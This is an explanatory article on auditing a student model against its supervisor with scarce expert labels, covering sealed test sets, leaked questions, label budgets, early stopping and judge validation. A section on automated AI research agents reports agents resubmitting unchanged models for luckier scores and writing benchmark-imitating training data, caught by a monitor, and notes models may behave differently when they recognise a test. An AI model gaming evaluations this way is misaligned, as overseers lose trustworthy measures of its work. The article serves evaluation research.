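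The team also tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's initial opinions too crudely, and they tested only one method, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail at scale. But it does show that the method still needed to be tested in the new setting, despite its high score on the development task.

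### Tests the agents never saw

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had much stronger protections. The researchers had teams of five agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw a test question. For each behavior, they knew the names of three to five benchmarks and received scores on them. The researchers also told the agents that they would re-test the methods on another benchmark, but revealed nothing else about it and kept its data under a separate user account that the agents could not read.

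For all ten behaviors, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they no longer treated it as a test of the ones they chose. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which another model invents new conversations to provoke the bad behavior. They did not use Petri's results to select anything in these experiments, and the chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every behavior.

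Another experiment shows that a single benchmark can mislead. A team of agents developed methods for resisting prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model, and optimized them on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, so it did harm on the first and almost nothing on the second. On a fourth, it closed 69.4%. A developer whose only held-out check was the fourth benchmark would have concluded that the method worked in general.

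High scores also became less informative near the top of the rankings. On Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, the worst-ranked method tested for deception scored 8.1, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The mid-ranked method was therefore much safer than the worst, but Petri detected no further improvement in the winner. For prompt injection, the winner was slightly better than the mid-ranked method, at 2.1 against 2.5. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each behavior and do not claim to know whether the gains level off.

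A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which accurately describes selection bias. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported method. But the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also warn that the winning scores are biased upwards even without cheating, because they are the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

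### Why public test sets have lasted

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years with little harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But accuracy gains on the old test sets corresponded to larger gains on the new ones, whereas overfitting would have made the new gains smaller. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

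In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found much the same in 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set, and a private part decides the winner. Even among the top entries, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of difference between the public and private scores.

Size explains part of the contrast with an expert-labelled audit. The main ImageNet test has 50,000 images, and at that size the false lead of the best of 100 students would be 0.4 points instead of 4.3. Mania and colleagues calculated that a researcher could score a fixed list of more than 250,000 models on it with a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one point of the truth. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine learning test sets usually have at least ten thousand examples,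 which leaves little cause for concern as long as scores do not guide later models. One outlier in Roelofs and colleagues' data was a competition with a public test set of only 90 examples.

But size cannot be the whole explanation. A speech-recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, yet its top entries did slightly better on the private part. The entrants' incentives probably mattered. They knew a hidden test would decide the prize, so overfitting the public scores could only hurt them. Blum and Hardt add that people who ignore all but clear improvements on their best score are in effect following the Ladder's rule. The agents in the April study had neither restraint. Their goal was the score itself, they could try far more variations than a person, and they used small differences between random seeds.

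### Leaked questions

An audit set can also lose its value if its contents enter the training data. Experts may paste questions into a chatbot, or a developer may collect logs of earlier audits and train on them. If the correct answers leak too, the student can score 100% on those questions. The supervisor in the running example scores 70%, so the student would appear 30 points ahead on the leaked questions, whatever its true gain. If one question in six had leaked, a student no better than its supervisor would appear five points ahead on the whole audit. Labeling more questions from the same leaked source would not reduce this error.

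Leaks can also hide a real gain. If the questions enter the training data with the *supervisor's* answers attached, the student may learn to repeat those answers, even where the supervisor is wrong and the student would otherwise have been right. The audit will then overstate how much the student copies the supervisor. A developer should therefore keep the audit questions out of the supervisor's labelling queue, even though including them would not expose the gold labels.

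To check for leaked answers, the developer can compare the student's accuracy on old questions with its accuracy on new ones of the same kind. If leaks have raised accuracy on the old questions from 75% to 85%, detecting the difference takes about 250 labels in each group. The new questions must be no harder than the old ones, which Recht and colleagues found difficult to achieve even when they copied the original procedure. Training data that imitates a benchmark is harder to catch than leaked answers. In ten of the attempts that Chen and colleagues flagged, agents wrote training data in a benchmark's format without having any of its questions.

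Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and keeping the labels secret does nothing to prevent that.

### What each defense costs in labels

The most reliable protection is a *sealed set*, the part of the audit set on which the developer scores the student only once, after making all choices about it. In the running example, the sealed set needs 463 random labels for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain, or about 70 if experts label only disagreements. Those 70 labels have the further advantage that experts can produce them after the developer has frozen the student, so they cannot have influenced its training. The developer can use the rest of the audit set freely during development.

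Reusing the audit set becomes a problem when a student fails and the developer, having seen the result, trains a better student and scores it on the same set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after a round of use. This keeps each new estimate unbiased and leaves the old labels available for development, but every round requires another full set. It also doesn't prevent lucky passes. A developer who tests ten students that are no better than the supervisor, each on a fresh set, still has a 22% chance of passing at least one. Correcting for ten attempts raises the number of labelled disagreements needed for each student from 70 to about 118.

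The audit needs fewer labels if it releases less information. If the developer learns only whether each student passed, and stops at the first pass, then all it has learned from the audit set before training the tenth student is that the first nine failed. It could in principle have planned all ten students in advance, so they count as a fixed list, and one set of 785 random labels is enough for all of them. Dwork and colleagues use similar reasoning for an algorithm that outputs only yes or no. The argument fails if the developer also learns by how much a student failed or which questions it got wrong.

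| Defense | Labels in the running example |
|---|---|
| One sealed test | 463 random, or about 70 disagreements |
| Pass or fail on one shared set, up to ten students | 785 random |
| Fresh disagreements for each of up to ten students | about 118 each, 1,180 at most |
| A test on a wholly new dataset | 463 random, or about 70 disagreements, per dataset |

Using fresh disagreements for each attempt requires fewer expert labels than using the shared set if the developer expects to need no more than six attempts. Experts cannot label only the disagreements in the shared set, because each student disagrees with the supervisor on different questions.

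Developers often want more than a pass or a fail while they are still working. Rounding the scores gives some protection, but only if the rounding is very coarse. Blum and Hardt showed that their voting procedure still works when the scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*, which is 4.5 points for 500 labels. Rounding coarsely enough to stop this procedure would hide the five-point gain the developer wants to see. Adding random noise also makes gains harder to detect. Noise as large as the sampling error doubles the variance, which is equivalent to throwing away half the labels.

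When several agents work in parallel, they should also share a single record of the best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels sufficient for the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so nine agents with separate accounts would need nine times as many labels as nine agents sharing one.

None of these measures protects against a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. If the most common answer to a mathematics problem is usually right, it will usually be right in the sealed set too. In the April study, tricks that exploit such patterns also worked on test questions the researchers took from a different source or difficulty level. Only a dataset on a new task is likely to expose these tricks, and it requires new questions, another set of answers from the supervisor and often different experts.

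One new dataset may not be enough, since the best method in that study recovered 94% of the gap on one dataset and 47% on another. With the budget for 463 random labels on a single new dataset, a developer could instead label about 70 disagreements on each of six. The developer would still have a nearly 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain on each dataset, and would also learn how much the gain varies between them.

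## Planning a complete audit on a fixed budget

A developer with a few hundred gold labels has to decide whether to train the student on them or use them to check it. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, describes oversight mainly as a problem of cost. People could assess most of a model's individual actions if they spent long enough on each, but a model takes too many actions for that. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best with far fewer, much more expensive labels.

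In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off on yes/no language tasks. They priced a gold label at $1 and a label from a small, unreliable model at $0.10, and trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first and the gold labels second. Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best with $256 to $512, and buying only gold labels worked best with $1,024 or more. On three of the tasks, the best mix at each price reached 70% accuracy for $65, 77% for $257, 82% for $1,025 and 87% for $4,097.

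These figures also show how much accuracy a developer loses by reserving labels for an audit. Between the last two budgets, accuracy rose by about 2.5 points per doubling. On that curve, moving 70 of 1,025 gold labels from training to an audit would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point. With a budget of $257, the loss would be about 1.6 points, and a $65 budget would leave no labels for training. Larger models should lose less accuracy. On MMLU, 256 gold labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not do so reliably for the 8B model.

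Later work also suggests that a few good labels can substantially improve training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that human effort made up only a couple of percent of its training pool but accounted for most of the improvement in its reward models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that, in strategy games, students trained on the supervisor's most trustworthy labels beat students trained on the same number of gold labels in 8 of 12 comparisons. Gold labels may therefore be more useful for training a filter than for training the student directly.

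### Labels for training a judge

The developer can also spend gold labels on improving a cheap judge. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, worked out how to divide *n* labels between training a judge and correcting its bias. If *s* labels go to training, the variance of the corrected estimate is roughly

(*a* × *s*^(−α) + *b*) / (*n* − *s*),

where *a*, *b* and α describe how quickly the judge improves. More training shrinks the numerator, but it also leaves fewer labels in the denominator. In a test on predicting critics' ratings from 10,000 labelled wine reviews, the best share for training was about 10%, and anything from 5% to 20% did nearly as well. Their method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings. The best share is larger for smaller budgets, and their fitted curve gives about 15% for 500 labels. With very few labels, prompting the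 judge worked better than training it.

Training the judge has to improve it enough to make up for the labels that training uses. The judge in the earlier example had an R² of 0.36, so using a fifth of the labels to train it would help only if its R² rose above 0.49.

An auditor can't use the same labels to train the judge and to measure its bias. Suppose the judge memorizes the 200 answers it trained on. It agrees with the experts on all 200, so its bias appears to be zero, but it may still overrate the other 10,000 answers by six points. The auditor would subtract nothing and report an accuracy of 81% instead of 75%. Using the labels to choose the judge's prompt causes a milder version of the same problem.

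With cross-fitting, which Ye and colleagues describe as compatible with their method, the auditor can use every label for both training and correction. The auditor might divide the labels into five parts and train five judges, each on four of the parts, then measure each judge's errors on the part it has not seen. This doesn't work for the student, because the developer will release a single model, and the labels used to train that model can't fairly test it.

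### Stopping early

An auditor who keeps checking the results and stops at the first significant one will raise too many false alarms, even though paying experts to label another 50 disagreements seems wasteful when the student has won 15 of the first 18. If the student and supervisor are equally good, ten evenly spaced tests at the usual 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant difference, and 100 tests have about a 37% chance. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness.

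Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with a test designed for repeated checking. In the running example, the auditor wants to know whether the student wins two thirds of its disagreements with the supervisor or only half. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each label:

- If the student wins, multiply the score by 4/3, because a win is 4/3 times as likely at a two-thirds rate as at an even split.
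- If the supervisor wins, multiply it by 2/3.
- Stop and declare a gain if the score reaches 16, which is 0.80/0.05.
- Stop without declaring a gain if it falls to 0.21, which is 0.20/0.95.

These limits give about 80% power and a one-sided false alarm rate of about 5%. Ten straight wins for the student or four straight losses end the test. If the gain is real, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.057 per label and averages about 1.91 at the end, so the test takes about 34 labels on average (1.91/0.057). If the two are equally good, it takes about 23. A fixed sample with the same error rates needs 54 labels.

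The earlier figure of 70 disagreements was for a stricter two-sided test. At that level, Wald's test needs about 43 on average. Because these are averages, some audits will need more. When the gain is real, roughly one audit in five will need more than the 54 labels of the fixed sample, so the developer should have extra labels in reserve.

An auditor who declares a gain only when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check. If the student and supervisor are equally good, the score is as likely to be multiplied by 4/3 as by 2/3, so on average it stays the same. It therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most one in 20.

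*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same idea to build a *confidence sequence*, an interval that stays valid no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor in effect bets against every possible value of the accuracy and rules out a value once the bet against it has grown 20-fold. Hsu and Shekhar also tested rules for choosing the next question, and random choice sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

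A narrow interval that stays valid under early stopping takes many labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined human labels with model judgments on Chatbot Arena. Its method needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval ten points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most 385 random labels if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Early stopping is therefore better for detecting a gain than for measuring it precisely. It also tends to exaggerate the gain. For example, an audit that stopped after ten straight wins would give an estimate of 15 points instead of five.

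Some early-stopping tools save computation but few expert labels. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing a model once its score is precise enough. In tests with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. Many of those trials were repeated attempts, which need no new gold label if the answer is fixed. The software is slower to stop when the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a short run could easily miss rare successes. An auditor looking for rare serious errors also needs to be slower to stop, for the same reason.

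### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the student and supervisor in the running example have answered 2,000 new questions. They disagree on 300 and agree on 1,700. The developer wants to know whether the student is better, whether it has copied the supervisor's errors, and whether fewer than 1% of its answers contain serious errors.

In a pilot, two experts independently answer 40 separate questions, half of them disagreements, to test the instructions and measure how long a label takes. If the experts differ on four questions, each expert's estimated error rate is about 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 13%. For comparison, an audit of 5,604 final expert labels in *LongBanana* (2026), an image-generation benchmark, corrected 3.34% of them. The developer plans for a 5% error rate and assumes that experts won't be able to settle one question in ten. If the error rate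 were 13%, the audit would need about 130 usable disagreements instead of 86.

**Decision rule.** Before drawing the sealed set, the developer writes down what each result will mean:

- The student may replace the supervisor if it wins significantly more disagreements on the exact test and the experts find no serious errors.
- It may also label training data for the next model if the whole 95% interval for copied errors is below 5% of questions.

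*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a rule. The study tested whether models could replace human judges in checking benchmark questions. Its pre-registered verdict required the best model to do clearly worse than a panel of three people, and its "kill condition" was the best model matching a panel of five. The study excluded one dataset from the verdict because the human judgments on it were too unreliable.

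For the **sealed set**, the developer freezes the student and an outsider draws the questions. If 5% of the labels are wrong, detecting the five-point gain requires 86 usable disagreements. Detecting the copied errors also requires about 100 usable agreements and answers from a comparison model that never saw the supervisor's labels.

If experts notice 80% of serious errors and find none in a sample of *n* agreements, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors among agreements is about 3.75/*n*. Agreements make up 85% of the pool, so lowering the limit to 1% of all answers takes about 320 usable agreements, 220 more than the copying check needs.

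| Purpose | Usable labels | Questions sent to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | – | 40 |
| Gain | 86 disagreements | 96 |
| Copied errors | 100 agreements | 111 |
| Serious errors | 220 more agreements | 245 |
| Total | 406, plus the pilot | 492 |

Half of the questions serve only to rule out serious errors, and a fifth are used to measure the gain. Including second opinions and tie-breaks in the pilot, the experts give about 536 answers. At $100 an hour, that costs about $22,000 if each answer takes 25 minutes, or $430,000 if each takes eight hours. The experts should label the disagreements first, because the developer can stop after 136 questions if the student fails on them.

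Suppose the student wins 56 of the 86 disagreements, which gives *p* = 0.007. The measured gain is 4.5 points, or 5.0 after correcting for label errors, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 8.1. The experts reject the shared answer on 84 of the 320 agreements. After the same correction, the student and supervisor share errors on about 20% of the pool.

The comparison model is right on 36 of those 84. To allow for chance differences between the two models, the auditor also counts the opposite cases, in which the student is right while the supervisor and the comparison model are both wrong. There are 12 among the 86 disagreements. Weighting each count by its share of the pool gives

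(36/320 × 85%) − (12/86 × 15%) = 7.5%,

with an interval of roughly 4% to 11%. If the experts find no serious errors, the student may replace the supervisor, but it may not label training data for its successor.

A real audit of a medical school examination used a similar design. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, compared an examiner's scores with a model's on 8,405 checklist items from students' interviews with simulated patients. They sent all 882 disagreements to three experts, who saw neither score, and had experts check 752 of the agreements. On the 818 disagreements where the experts reached a majority, the model was right 65.5% of the time and the examiner 27.9%. Across the whole examination, this made the model about 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the examiner.

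If the items were independent, about 45 disagreements would have been enough to show that the model was ahead. The experts confirmed 99.1% of the agreements they checked, so shared errors appeared rare. But the experts worked from the same transcripts as the model, while the examiner had scored the live interview, which could have favored the model. Feng and colleagues say that replacing a human rater would require a reference standard independent of the transcripts.

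### What different budgets can settle

The table shows what the developer in the running example could learn by spending an entire budget on a single question, if every label is correct. The first three rows use 80% power.

| | 50 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable gain, disagreements only | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
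| Smallest detectable gain, random labels | 14 points | 7.5 points | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Smallest detectable share of copied errors, random labels | – | 6.7% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Margin of error for the student's accuracy | ±12 points | ±6 points | ±3.8 points | ±1.9 points |
| Upper limit on serious errors after a clean random sample | 6% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.15% |

With 50 labels, a developer can detect a gain of about five points by labelling only disagreements, but can't say much else about the student. With 200, it can test for both a gain and substantial copying, but can't rule out serious errors at the 1% level. About 500 are enough for the complete audit above. With 2,000, the developer could repeat that audit on four different tasks or look for much smaller effects on one. However, collecting 2,000 disagreements would take over 13,000 answers from the supervisor.

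### How many labels people use now

Most published label counts come from studies that check a model judge, not from audits of a student against its supervisor. Many researchers skip even that check. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to analyze 3,334 text-generation papers from four conferences (*What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, 2026). In 2025, 46% of the papers used a model as a judge, but only 16% compared its judgments with people's.

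When researchers do check, they often label between 40 and 260 items. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which presents Anthropic's behavior-testing tool, is at the low end, with 40 labelled transcripts covering 12 behaviors, or about three per behavior. The researchers sensibly labelled these after they had finished designing the judge. Of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.73 to 0.93 and 0.54 to 0.87. This is enough to show that both models track human judgment, but it is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

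That uncertainty would matter to an auditor who wanted to use such a judge to save labels. If the judge's correlation were the same for differences between student and supervisor, the running example would need about 63 random gold labels at a correlation of 0.93 and about 223 at 0.73.

Other small checks leave similar gaps. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that one author agreed with the judge on 39 of 50 items. That is 78%, with an interval of 65% to 87%. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used 40 mathematics questions and 19 student raters. *ProactBench* (2026) had crowd workers rate 258 items, but only about four for each combination of model and trigger. The paper acknowledges that this is too few to check the judge separately for each model. An auditor comparing a student with its supervisor needs that separate check, because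 a judge may be more lenient towards one of them.

How researchers choose the items also affects what they can conclude. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. The sample contained equal numbers of claims that one of the judges had marked as supported and unsupported. The agreement rate on ordinary claims could therefore differ, and estimating it would require weighting the two groups by how common each is.

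Larger samples can reveal subtler problems. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect research integrity, and three people labelled each of 1,000 responses. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of these responses, each with a margin of error of about two points. The judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of the full set of responses. If that rate also holds for the labelled sample, both judges disagreed with the human majority on at least 7% of the same responses. A developer who used one judge to check the other would miss nearly all of these cases.

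*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained judges on 3,349 human labels and held out 590 items for testing, about 15% of its labels. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges on 1,994 items, each labelled by three experts. A sample of that size can detect a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two judges if one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the items.
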